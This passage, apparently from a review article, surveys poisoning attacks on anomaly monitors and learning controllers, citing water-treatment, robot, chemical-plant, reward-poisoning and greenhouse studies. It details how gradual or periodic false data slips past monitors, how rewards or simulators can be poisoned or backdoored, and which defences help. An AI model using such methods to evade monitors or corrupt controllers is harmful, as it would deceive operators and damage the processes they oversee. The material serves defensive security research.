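The gradual version worked best. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so this version used more extra traffic than the others, and part of its success may come from the larger volume rather than the gradual increase. Letting the monitor learn more than four patterns did not protect it.

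The traffic meters were accurate throughout. The extra traffic was real, although its only purpose was to mislead the monitor, so better-protected meters would not have helped.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated more poisoning techniques and developed a defence for the same type of monitor. *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues) had already analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and another backbone network, Geant, and found that PCA was difficult to tune well enough to work in practice, even without an attacker. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how other monitors would perform. People whose connection fails also soon notice a missed flood, unlike a small temperature error.

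### A detector for a water-treatment plant

Two later studies tested gradual poisoning on data from a physical process, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that their detector resisted every relevant attack in a standard dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) poisoned a very similar detector with most of the attacks they tried.

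Both studies used data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset contains 51 signals recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. In a typical attack, a tank's level sensor gives a falsely low reading, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

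The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings from them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The residual here is the difference between each reading y and its reconstruction ŷ. The researchers scaled each signal to give its normal range a width of 1, so a residual of 0.2 is a fifth of that range.

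In the 2021 study, the detector takes the largest residual among all the signals at each moment k:

R(k) = maxᵢ |yᵢ(k) − ŷᵢ(k)|

The monitor raises an alarm only if the error R(k) stays above a threshold τ for a whole window of consecutive readings. With τ = 0.2 and a window of three readings, values of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.18 do not raise an alarm, because the last one is below 0.2. This prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but an error that regularly dips below the threshold can continue indefinitely without being detected.

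Kravchik and colleagues had good reason to study a detector that retrains. They cite earlier work in which a detector trained on old data from a test plant was useless on newer data from the same plant until it was retrained.

The attacker in these experiments falsified one sensor's readings, which went to both the controller and the detector. The detector retrained only on data that had caused no alarm, so the false readings had to change gradually. Poisoning counted as successful if the detector raised no alarm during the poisoning, then missed the planned attack, and still raised no false alarms on normal data. The last condition matters because new false alarms during normal operation would attract attention.

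### Opposite results from the same plant

Kravchik and Shabtai tested the ten attacks in the dataset that falsified a sensor and that their model could represent. They could not conceal any of the ten at full strength. Most set a sensor to a value far outside its normal range. In one attack, the reported tank level exceeded the highest level in the training data by 81% of the normal range. In two attacks on a flow meter, the readings deviated by more than 20 times the normal range.

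The researchers then weakened the attacks to find the limit of this resistance. Four of the ten now went undetected, although one of these needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of the four. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the attack that had needed no poisoning.

In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues used seven of the same ten attacks, all on tank-level sensors. They compared a simple method of generating the false training data with a more elaborate one that uses the network's gradients.

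| | Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) | Kravchik and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | Recorded during staged attacks | Similar changes applied to normal data |
| Attacks tested | 10 | 7 of the same 10 |
| Signals in the model | 2, or 4 in follow-up tests | 3 or 4 |
| Readings per sequence | 2 | 2, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 in one follow-up test | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |
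| Full-strength attacks that succeeded | None | 4 to 7, depending on sequence length and method |

Thresholds, sequence lengths and the choice of signals all affected the results within each study, but they do not explain the contradiction. Two attacks on the level sensor of the first tank allow a fairly direct comparison. In both studies, the detector modelled the same four signals, looked at two readings at a time and used a threshold of 0.2. In the 2020 study it resisted even weakened versions of the attacks, while in the 2021 study one or two poisoned samples, each a stretch of false data covering at least one full cycle of the signal, were enough to defeat it.

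The most likely explanation is the difference in attack data. The 2020 study used the values recorded during the staged attacks. For the 2021 study, the researchers also wanted to know the true water level, but the recordings contained only the false one. Their attempts to reconstruct the true level were too imprecise, so they applied the same kinds of change to data from normal operation instead. The largest change equalled the full width of the normal range, so the false readings were generally closer to familiar values than those in the recorded attacks. The other signals also stayed as they were in normal operation, whereas in the recordings the plant had already reacted to the false level.

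A limit in the 2021 detector supports this explanation. Its last layer can't produce a value more than half a normal range beyond the normal limits. If the scaling was the same, the recorded tank level that was 81% above the normal range would give a residual of at least 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, whatever the detector had learned. The threshold was 0.2, so the detector that failed in 2021 would have caught that recorded attack too.

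The training also differed in smaller ways. For example, the 2020 study used only one reading every five seconds and accepted a larger reconstruction error. Neither study isolated the effect of these choices.

In the 2020 experiments, gradual poisoning could not make the detector accept crude attacks. The 2021 experiments used more moderate attacks. Two of the seven changed the water level gradually, and at the usual threshold of 0.2 the detector accepted them after only one or two poisoned samples, because their residuals were low even before the poisoning. A greenhouse is closer to the moderate case, because harmful temperature errors can stay within the normal range.

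### What made poisoning harder

In the 2021 study, longer sequences mostly helped the detector resist attacks. The table shows how many of the seven attacks succeeded at each length, and how much poisoning the simple method needed for the attack that faked a high level in the plant's third stage.

| Readings per sequence | Successes, simple method | Successes, gradient method | Poisoned samples for one attack, simple method |
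|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

A longer sequence gives the detector more context, so a false reading has to fit the readings before and after it. Each reading also appears in many overlapping sequences. The researchers measured detection performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that were correct. It fell slightly, from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40. This combined score does not show how many more false alarms the longer sequences caused.

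Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 also meant that attacks needed more poisoned samples, and many failed. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 before the detector raised false alarms on the SWaT data, so lowering it further to resist more attacks would cause false alarms.

That margin may be smaller in a plant that changes more. The SWaT data cover only 11 days, yet Kravchik and Shabtai had to exclude five other sensor attacks because the signals' statistics differed between the normal days and the attack days. A greenhouse detector would have to tolerate a growing canopy and a change of season, so its lowest usable threshold would probably be higher.

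The researchers counted an attack as a failure if they found no successful poisoning within 300 attempts. In tests on artificial signals, given unlimited time, they could make the detector accept any attack that its last layer allowed. On those signals, at least, the defences delayed such attacks but did not prevent them. The bounds for simpler online detectors are more reassuring, but they hold only if a share of the data is unpoisoned and keeps pulling the model back.

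The third defence ran two detectors side by side, one using 2 readings at a time and the other using 22, and raised an alarm if either detector did. The researchers tested it on artificial waves with the simple method.

| Detector | Poisoned samples needed, smaller attack | Poisoned samples needed, larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 readings | 5 | 8 |
| 22 readings | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

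Misleading the two detectors together took much more poisoning than misleading either alone, because the same false data had to work on both. But both detectors still learned from the falsified sensor, so neither provided the independent check that a fixed reference model can.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests on data from two water-distribution systems, one simulated and one physical. Poisoning succeeded in most configurations. Longer sequences helped the detector less consistently than in the earlier tests. On the physical system, the simple method failed when the detector used sequences of 30 readings, but the gradient method needed fewer samples at that length (32) than with sequences of 2 readings (135).

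The 2022 study also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the detector's training algorithm. The researchers prepared false data against one algorithm and used the same data on detectors trained with two others. According to their table of results, the data worked against the expected algorithm in 16 configurations, and against the other two in 13 (81%) and 9 (56%) of those. The paper's text gives 40% and 28% because it divides by 32 successes instead of the 16 in the table.

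The attack was harder to hide from a different type of neural network. In all 70 configurations, false data prepared for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns along the sequence. But the poisoning reduced this network's residuals by about as much as the autoencoder's, so the attack was detected by a smaller margin than before. Both results come from tests on artificial signals.

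### When the plant reacts to the poisoning

Recorded data does not change in response to an attack, so the 2022 study added a simulation with active control loops, in which the controller acts on a false reading and the effects appear in other sensors' readings. The simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, with 41 measurements and 20 controllers, a fuller version than the simplified one Cárdenas and colleagues used in their tests. The attacker could falsify one sensor's readings and wanted to force the plant to shut down without an early warning from the detector.

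All four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Without poisoning, the detector had raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none in three of the attacks. In the fourth it raised 71, but only after the false readings had ended and immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

This was much harder to achieve than with recorded data. The controllers could compensate for small and medium false readings, while large ones triggered the safety shutdown at once. Each false reading also disturbed several other signals, which could set off the detector. Whether an attack caused a shutdown could also depend on when it started. Kravchik and colleagues needed additional models to predict the plant's reactions, and they trained the ones that predicted shutdowns on between 518 and 19,537 test cases per attack. An attacker without an accurate simulator would have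 to gather such data on the real plant, where every test could be noticed.

The gradient method had done better on artificial signals, but it was so unpredictable in this simulation that the researchers used only the simple method. They concluded that results from recorded data do not carry over directly to systems that react, and that such attacks have to be tested on those systems.

The simulation also shows that poisoning can disturb a plant before the planned attack begins. In one set of tests, false readings caused shutdowns more often after four poisoned samples than without them. A greenhouse controller would also respond to the poisoned readings from the first day, so the crop might suffer while the monitor was being retrained. However, the disturbance would give staff an earlier chance to notice the problem.

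### How close these experiments come to a real attack

In the main tests, the attacker knew the detector's learned parameters, threshold and retraining schedule. The stated reason is that states are behind many attacks on industrial systems. This assumption is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the success rates closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

The SWaT experiments changed recorded data on a computer, and the chemical plant was simulated, so no study in this series poisoned the detector of a working plant. Kravchik and colleagues considered a physical test too expensive and possibly dangerous, because the attacks could cause high pressure, overheating or an overflow.

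The calculations were also slow. On artificial signals, each attempt took 28 to 84 seconds, and some attacks needed hundreds of attempts. The researchers consider this too slow for real-time poisoning. The delay would be much less of an obstacle in a process whose model is refitted once a week.

The time an attack takes may also help the defender. Kravchik and colleagues remark that ordinary drift and other changes in the process can make earlier poisoning ineffective, and that a human operator is more likely to notice a long attack. For many of the artificial signals, the poisoned data had to be several times larger than the original training set. Each sample in those tests covered two full cycles of the signal, so if the signal were a greenhouse temperature with a daily cycle, one sample would take two days. The pair of detectors would then have withstood the smaller attack for 24 days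 and the larger one for about four months, or three lettuce crops. This conversion is rough because artificial waves are much more regular than the temperature in a greenhouse.

Vakhnovskyi argued the opposite, that drift helps hide an attack. Both effects are plausible, but the experiments did not measure which is stronger. They also did not include human operators.

### Gradual drift and a monitor that doesn't retrain

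Even without retraining, a monitor may miss a slow enough change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how slow a change must be to go undetected in four simulated robots. Each robot had a controller trained by reinforcement learning and a separate neural network, called a world model, that predicted the robot's next observation. The monitor compared the size of the prediction errors with a baseline from before the change began.

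Each test episode lasted 1,000 steps. The observations were correct for the first 300 steps, and then an error was added to the readings related to speed. In steady drift, the error after t steps was ε × t, where ε is the drift rate. Hong tested 16 values of ε with several types of detector and ran 80 episodes for each combination.

The world model and the baseline stayed fixed during these episodes, so the experiment did not involve poisoning. It shows what a monitor can miss even without the problems that retraining adds.

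For each robot and detector, detection rose from rare to almost certain over a narrow range of drift rates. The table gives this threshold for different settings of one detector, which smooths the prediction error and flags it when it stays unusually high. A higher threshold means the monitor missed faster drift.

| Simulated robot | Average prediction error without drift | Detection threshold (ε) | Robot fell before an alarm |
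|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | To a lesser extent |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |

The world model was most accurate for the Hopper, but drift had to be faster there than on the other robots for the monitor to detect it, so an accurate model does not guarantee a sensitive monitor. For a given robot, the detector's settings predicted the detection threshold fairly well, but a single formula for all four robots did not. The owner of a different system would therefore have to measure its threshold directly.

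Enlarging the world model from 128 to 1,024 units per layer improved its predictions but hardly changed the detection threshold either. Hong explains that the detector judges errors relative to their normal variation, which shrank along with the errors. In the water-treatment experiment by Urbina and colleagues, by contrast, a better model reduced what the attacker could do without being detected.

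CUSUM, which adds up small residuals in a running score, raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. According to Hong, the test assumes that noise behaves the same way throughout, but a learned model's errors change as the robot moves through different situations. The advantage of accumulating evidence therefore depends on the model's ordinary errors being steady.

Hong also tested periodic drift, in which the error swung evenly above and below zero, and reports that no detector caught it at any intensity. It went undetected because the positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle. If this also held in a greenhouse, a monitor might miss a probe that read slightly too high every afternoon and slightly too low every night. The average temperature would be about right, but the controller would cool the greenhouse too much in the afternoon and heat it too much at night.

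At ε = 0.01, Hong measured prediction errors with about 200 times the normal power under steady drift and about normal power under periodic drift. The comparison is uneven, though, because the steady error grows to 700 × ε by the end of an episode, while the periodic error never exceeds ε. The strongest periodic drift, at ε = 0.5, is better evidence because Hong reports that its peaks were far above the noise.

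In these simulations, periodic errors appear to have been much harder to detect than steady ones, but there is some doubt about the claim that detection stayed near zero everywhere. For the Walker2d robot, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes even when there was almost no drift, and those false alarms seem unlikely to disappear under periodic drift.

The Hopper often fell before the monitor could respond. At one intermediate drift rate, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data. No detector raised an alarm at that rate. The Hopper was already unstable and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, but faster drift made it fall sooner.

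An alarm is useful only if it comes before the damage is final. It can come too late in a greenhouse, just as it can in a system that falls over. In the earlier CUSUM example, it came after the harvest. A detection rate without a detection time is therefore of little use in judging a monitor for a slow process.

Hong's results come from robots with simple neural networks and artificial errors, so they are more useful as a warning about how to test monitors than as a source of numbers for a greenhouse.

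### Telling hostile drift from honest drift

A monitor that detects a change still can't identify its cause. Software that learns from data streams often uses a drift detector to decide when to retrain. In a common design, the first signs of change trigger a warning, and the software starts storing recent examples and training a new model on them in the background. If the change becomes large enough, the new model replaces the old one.

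Retraining in response to detected drift assumes that the drift is genuine. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that an attacker can insert false data that imitate concept drift. They conclude that existing drift detectors can't distinguish this from real drift. The false drift may cause the software to adapt when nothing has changed, or slow its adaptation to a real change. In the first case, the drift detector itself starts the training on corrupted data.

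Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that insert individual false examples from those that imitate a new pattern. Isolated false examples may look like noise, which a robust method can give less weight. A consistent false pattern is harder to dismiss because it resembles the changes a drift detector is supposed to find. A probe whose error grows smoothly for weeks is closer to the second type.

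The proposed detector is a neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. It learns a compressed description of the current data and, like an autoencoder, uses reconstruction errors to detect change. The researchers modified its training to reduce the influence of corrupted examples. They also introduced *Relative Loss of Robustness*, a measure of how a drift detector's performance changes as the amount of hostile data increases. This is useful because the detector that performs best on honest data may not perform best under attack.

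They tested their detector and existing ones on streams in which all or only some of the examples had correct answers, and report that theirs was highly robust. The streams with fewer answers are more like a greenhouse's data, but the researchers assumed that examples were independent, as several of the theoretical studies do. The task was also to classify examples, and at least some correct answers arrived during the stream, whereas a greenhouse gets a single one at harvest.

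Greater robustness also does not remove the ambiguity that Shinohara and colleagues proved exists for linear plants. A drift detector that uses only the readings can detect an imitation only if it is imperfect, for example if the temperature reading changes but the humidity reading does not change with it as it should.

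## Experiments on controllers that learn, and on their rewards

A poisoned controller acts directly on the process, unlike a poisoned monitor, which fails to raise an alarm when it should. Many newer greenhouse controllers use reinforcement learning. They learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

The designer has to build the reward from quantities that the software can calculate at every step. Energy use and temperature error are available within minutes, but crop weight usually isn't, so designers often use the quick measures in place of the harvest. A controller can then receive more reward while the crop gets worse.

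### A good score and a poor crop

Suppose a lettuce controller loses reward for heating costs and for deviations from the target temperature, and has found two policies. The table compares them over one crop, using invented figures per square metre.

| | Holds the target | Runs slightly cool |
|---|---|---|
| Heating cost | €2.00 | €1.80 |
| Temperature penalty | €0.00 | €0.10 |
| Total reward | −2.00 | −1.90 |
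| Value of the harvest | €10.00 | €9.60 |
| Harvest value minus heating | €8.00 | €7.80 |

The controller selects the cooler policy because it scores 0.10 more, although it leaves the grower €0.20 worse off. This happens because the designer set the temperature penalty too low, not because anyone falsified anything. The error would be visible only in the harvest.

A heavier penalty would fix this example, but Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain why the weight is hard to choose in practice. If it is too heavy, the controller becomes overcautious and yields fall. If it is too light, the controller tolerates long periods of bad climate. Their alternative is to let the grower set a budget d for climate violations over the whole crop, while the software adjusts the penalty weight λ during training:

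λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

J is the expected total violations under the current policy, and α sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while violations exceed the budget and falls when they are below it.

In a simulated 40-day lettuce crop, this controller had 18.65% fewer violations and made 2.91% more profit than one with a fixed penalty. The improvement can't be attributed to the budget alone, because the new controller also had a different type of neural network and extra information about the time of day. Training and testing used the same weather record, with perfect forecasts.

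The method also needs trustworthy measurements. The budget limits only violations that appear in the sensor data, and the reward includes the crop's half-hourly gain in dry weight, which growers can't measure directly.

### Experiments with falsified rewards

In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards that the controller receives while it learns. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tested this on eight standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and making simple robots walk. The attacker did not know the learning algorithm or how the simulated world worked, and could alter the reward at between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps.

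Altering rewards at random times did little harm in most tests. Altering them based on the controller's actions usually led to a much worse policy, but this failed in a few cases, such as one algorithm's training on the landing task.

Faulty instruments can also mislead a controller when their errors vary with its actions. Suppose that one policy earns 100 over 1,000 steps and another earns 90. An energy meter that adds a false cost of 0.05 at every step reduces the totals to 50 and 40, so the better policy still scores higher. If the meter adds the false cost only while the lamps are on, and the better policy uses them for 300 steps and the other for 50, the totals become 85 and 87.5. The controller then learns the wrong policy, even though the total error is smaller. An engineer who checks a reward signal should therefore look for errors that vary with what the controller does, not just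 for a wrong average.

Xu and colleagues also found, on the one task where they checked, that after a short initial period the controller rarely took the actions that triggered an alteration, because it had learned to avoid them. A log from late in training could therefore look almost clean even though the policy was still wrong, which is a good reason to keep the early records.

However, each alteration was larger than the gap between the best and worst policies' average reward per step, so a check on single rewards might catch some of them. The tasks, which ran in physics simulators, also involved fast processes. A walking robot with a bad policy falls within seconds, whereas a bad policy's effects on a crop take weeks to appear.

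*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) contains the published experiment closest to a slow process. It uses a simple model of a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and one valve, which is either open or shut. The controller learns to keep costs low instead of earning rewards. When the costs it receives are accurate, it learns to open the valve at the high and middle levels and shut it at the low level. The attacker wants it to keep the valve shut at the high level, which would make the reservoir overflow.

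Huang and Zhu proved that the attacker can't succeed if every change to the costs is smaller than

(1 − β) × D.

D measures how far the controller's estimates of long-term cost would have to move before it switched to the attacker's policy. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the controller gives future costs. In the example, β = 0.8 and D = 17.66, so the guaranteed limit is about 3.5, compared with true costs between −10 and 30.

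This guarantee is weaker for controllers that give more weight to distant rewards. If D stayed the same and β were 0.99, the limit would be only about 0.18. A greenhouse controller needs a β close to 1 because the harvest is far off. The weaker guarantee doesn't prove that attacks become easier, since the limit is conservative and an attacker who exceeds it may still fail.

Changing the costs at one water level could also change what the controller did at another. An attacker who could falsify the costs by any amount, but at only one of the three levels, could make the controller adopt the overflow policy. Protecting most of the reward data may therefore not prevent such an attack.

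Other work also suggests that some attacks are too weak to succeed. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the learned policy stays correct when the attacker's limits are tight enough. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies tasks whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, and identifies exactly which ones are vulnerable. To succeed on a resistant task, an attacker needs a total amount of falsification that grows in proportion to the length of training, while a vulnerable task requires much less. Nobody seems to have worked out whether controlling a realistic greenhouse is a vulnerable task, and a greenhouse's dynamics are not linear.

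Experiments on stored reward records are even simpler. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) altered the rewards in a dataset before the learner used it. One test had two states and four records, and others used small grids where the learner had to find a path. In these tests the learner adopted the path or policy that the attacker had chosen. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), a review, describes a similar test on a simulated vehicle, in which the attacker changed each reward only slightly. The review found very few studies of defences.

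*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studied software that learns to set electricity prices from the data of many microgrids, which are small local power networks. The attacker had more realistic access in this test, controlling a small fraction of the microgrids. The false data slowed the learning considerably, and larger changes to the data caused the software to operate at a loss. Customers paid more, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand.

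Gunn and colleagues' defence removes the records with the most influence on the next update. That makes sense when there are many comparable microgrids. But a single greenhouse has few records of a heatwave or a boiler failure, and those genuine records might be the most influential in its log, in which case the defence would remove them.

| Study | Task | What the attacker could change | Effect |
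|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight simulated control tasks | Rewards at 0.5–20% of steps | Usually a much worse policy, with some failures |
| Huang and Zhu | Toy reservoir with three levels | Costs, within a size limit | Attack impossible below a calculated limit |
| *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* | Toy two-state and grid problems | Stored rewards | Learner adopted the attacker's policy |
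| Gunn and colleagues | Electricity pricing for microgrids | Data from a small fraction of microgrids | Slower learning, or operation at a loss |

*When Critics Disagree* (2026) found that, in a simulated wireless network, reward changes timed to the learner's state did more harm than changes at regular intervals. A controller that withstands regular or random tampering in an experiment may therefore still be vulnerable to tampering timed to its state.

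*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that whoever controls a training simulator can also poison a controller without altering or even seeing its rewards. The attacker implants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the controller observes a certain trigger. Most greenhouse controllers train in simulators, so this attack is relevant to them. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested a backdoor on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, so poisoned controllers have been tested physically, but on a machine that finishes its task quickly.

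### An audit of greenhouse rewards

A single reward total doesn't show how a controller earned it. In July 2026, Bie, Xu and Wang proposed dividing the reward into named components in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, so that growers could see whether a controller earned its score by, for example, keeping a comfortable temperature or using the equipment less.

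The tests ran in GreenLight-Gym, a greenhouse simulator from van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024). Its standard reward combines the value of crop growth and the cost of energy. Bie and colleagues compared this with a mixture of 70% standard reward and 30% seven components, including temperature comfort, humidity, and whether the controller added carbon dioxide when there was enough light for the plants to use it.

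The mixture did not make the controllers clearly better or worse. For tomatoes, the average score on the standard reward was 169.5 with the components and 168.8 without them. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match records from real greenhouses and repeated the training. The scores were then 89.4 with the components and 89.5 without them, and the results varied from run to run.

The components made some decisions easier to explain, but only before the adjustment to real greenhouses. Bie and colleagues fitted a simple set of if-then rules to each controller's actions. With the standard reward, the rules explained 65% of the variation in the use of the thermal screen and 63% for the lamps. With the components, they explained 84% for both. After the adjustment, the rules explained about 94% of the variation on average with either reward.

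The most useful evidence about proxy rewards comes from logs of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in which teams grew real crops. Bie and colleagues scored each team's climate and equipment use with the same components, then compared the scores with the yields. The rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, was 0.83 for cucumbers but only 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. Even the cucumber result came from six teams and could be chance (p = 0.058). A reward that sounds sensible to a plant scientist may therefore be a poor predictor of which crop will yield most.

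The audit also shows that a comparison can easily raise a false alarm. The simulator added up 96 scores per day, while the real logs gave one, so the temperature scores appeared about five units apart. After the researchers put both on the same scale, the gap shrank to between 0.07 and 0.10.

Bie and colleagues study badly designed rewards, without an attacker. Their audit might still help in Vakhnovskyi's scenario, where a false reward favours energy savings over crop quality, because the grower could see which component had increased. But most components depend on the greenhouse's own sensors, so a false temperature probe would corrupt both the controller's reward and the audit's temperature score. The equipment-use component has a related weakness because it is calculated from the controller's commands, not from an energy meter. Bie and colleagues recommend using measured quantities where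 possible, which would also make the audit a better check on false data.

### Poisoned chargers and solar inverters

In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (September 2026), Haider, Nadeem and Rahman tested both poisoning controllers and repairing them. One neural network controlled ten electric-vehicle chargers, and another controlled five solar inverters, which feed power from solar panels into the grid. Both networks learned from examples of correct outputs, not from rewards. The attacker left the sensor readings alone but replaced the correct outputs with harmful ones during part of training.

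The researchers then simulated a day on a local power network. The poisoned charger controller drew 500 kW, compared with 27 kW for the clean one. Losses on the network rose by 30%, and the voltage was outside its permitted range all day. (The clean network had violations 3.47% of the time. Another set of results in the same paper gives 0% for the clean network and 61.4% for the poisoned one, without explaining the difference.)

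An operator would notice a load of 500 kW, but the fault in the poisoned solar controller was less obvious. In 82% of test cases, the controller commanded more power than the sunlight could supply. A check on average output would not have revealed this, because the average was 44.6 kW, against 44.2 kW for the clean controller.

Checking a controller against a single physical law could also mislead. Power should equal voltage times current, and the poisoned charger controller never broke this rule beyond the test's tolerance. The clean one broke it in 25% of test cases, because its training discouraged violations but did not rule them out.

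To repair the controllers, the researchers used unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. A simple method reverses the usual learning rule. It adjusts the model so that its error on the poisoned examples increases, then trains it on clean examples. The improved method also penalises physically impossible outputs. In the first stage, it mainly minimises

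−(error on the poisoned examples) + λ × (violations of physical rules),

where λ sets the weight of the physical rules.

| Charger controller | Power drawn | Time with voltage outside limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0 kW | 3.47% |
| Poisoned | 500.0 kW | 100% |
| After simple unlearning | 115.3 kW | 100% |
| After unlearning with physical rules | 27.0 kW | 3.48% |

After repair with the simple method, the controller still drew more than four times the correct power. The usual tests did not reveal this, because the model no longer reproduced the poisoned outputs and had regained most of its accuracy on clean data. Tests of a repaired controller should therefore measure its effect on the process as well as whether it has unlearned the bad data.

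The repair took 38 seconds for the charger controller. Restoring a copy saved before the attack and repeating the lost training took only 2 seconds, but this required having an uncorrupted copy and knowing the date of the attack.

The improved method is demanding because somebody must know which training examples were false. Haider and colleagues assume that audit logs contain these examples, or that an investigator who knows when the attack happened and what it looked like can recreate them. They state that using approximate copies would increase physical violations by less than two percentage points, but their detailed sensitivity results cover only the weight of the physical rules and the length of the retraining.

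A greenhouse would rarely have such a log. After a poor harvest, the grower may not know whether any data were false, let alone which weeks to remove. The physical rules would also help less, because a charger that exceeds its available capacity breaks a rule an engineer can find in a datasheet, while a greenhouse half a degree colder than its log shows is physically normal.

### What a simulated season leaves out

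Simulation makes this research practical. A standard training run by Bie and colleagues had 500,000 steps of 15 minutes, equivalent to about 14 years in a greenhouse. GreenLight-Gym runs 17 times faster than the simulator it is based on. *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021) collected data in a real tomato greenhouse but tested its controllers in a commercial simulator, because experiments on real crops take a long time.

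Fast simulation removes much of the delay that makes slow processes risky. A simulated harvest can come minutes after planting, and many simulators output the crop's growth at every step. Researchers could restore the delay by hiding the true yield from the learner until harvest, but the poisoning experiments described here do not seem to do so.

A simulator's results also depend on the accuracy of its crop model, and they can't show harm that the model leaves out, such as disease or a loss of flavour. The climate model has errors too. Bie and colleagues' adjusted simulator predicted temperature better on average, but for one team's greenhouse the typical error grew by 0.83 °C, which is more than many of the sensor errors a grower would want to study with it.

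*AGROS*, by Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, describes a Dutch trial in which cucumbers grew in three identical greenhouse compartments at Wageningen University & Research from January to May 2023. Experienced growers ran one compartment, and a reinforcement-learning controller trained in simulation ran another. The third had a digital twin, which simulates the greenhouse and crop to compare possible strategies.

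The learned controller produced a healthy crop, but the growers made the highest profit. Dieleman, Elings and colleagues partly explain this in *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*. At the prices in the trial, a unit of lamp light cost 4.4 cents during peak hours. The cucumber it produced was worth 4.3 cents at the growers' assumed yield of 25 grams, but only 3.6 cents at the digital twin's lower figure of 21 grams.

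The learned controller had trained on a simulated crop that also used light very efficiently, so the controller ran the lamps about as much as the growers did. The real crop in its compartment used the light less efficiently than the growers' crop did. Nobody had attacked the controller, but its simulated reward had overvalued light, and further training in the same simulator would not have revealed this.

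The researchers don't know why the growers' crop did better. They suggest that the larger day-to-day swings in temperature and light under both automatic systems may have reduced the crops' efficiency. If so, the controllers helped cause a loss that the simulator did not predict. Each method was tested in only one compartment, so chance differences between compartments could also explain the result.

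The learned controller was trained in simulation, so the trial provides little evidence about poisoning during operation. *IGrow* is more relevant because it describes a pilot in real tomato greenhouses in which software recalibrated a simulator with data from the growing crop and then revised the control strategy. Yields were 10.15% higher than those of expert growers, and net profit was 92.70% higher. The pilot shows that learning from a live crop can be profitable, but it did not test security. In January 2026, Wageningen University & Research started another cucumber trial with the same three types of control, according to its *AI, Digital Twin and cultivation experts' knowledge take on the challenge*.

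No published experiment appears to have poisoned a learning controller, or falsified its reward, over a real growing cycle. Such an experiment would be slow and deliberately risk a crop. It would also need several poisoned and several clean compartments, because crop performance can differ without an attack, as it did in the cucumber trial, where researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. Staff in that trial measured plant traits every week, which might have exposed a failing controller long before the last harvest. The simulated experiments lack this check.

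## Detecting and repairing damage when true outcomes are few and late

Software that monitors a model for errors usually needs true outcomes, and the most important one is known only at harvest. The software seldom has weekly plant measurements like those in the Wageningen trial.

### Late outcomes and drift detectors

Many drift detectors count how often a model's predictions are wrong. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that the usual methods for learning under concept drift assume that each correct answer arrives together with its input, which rarely happens in working systems. According to *DT-GOL* (2026), when delays are long, such detectors miss drift, and learners that adapt continuously without a detector lose the feedback that guides them.

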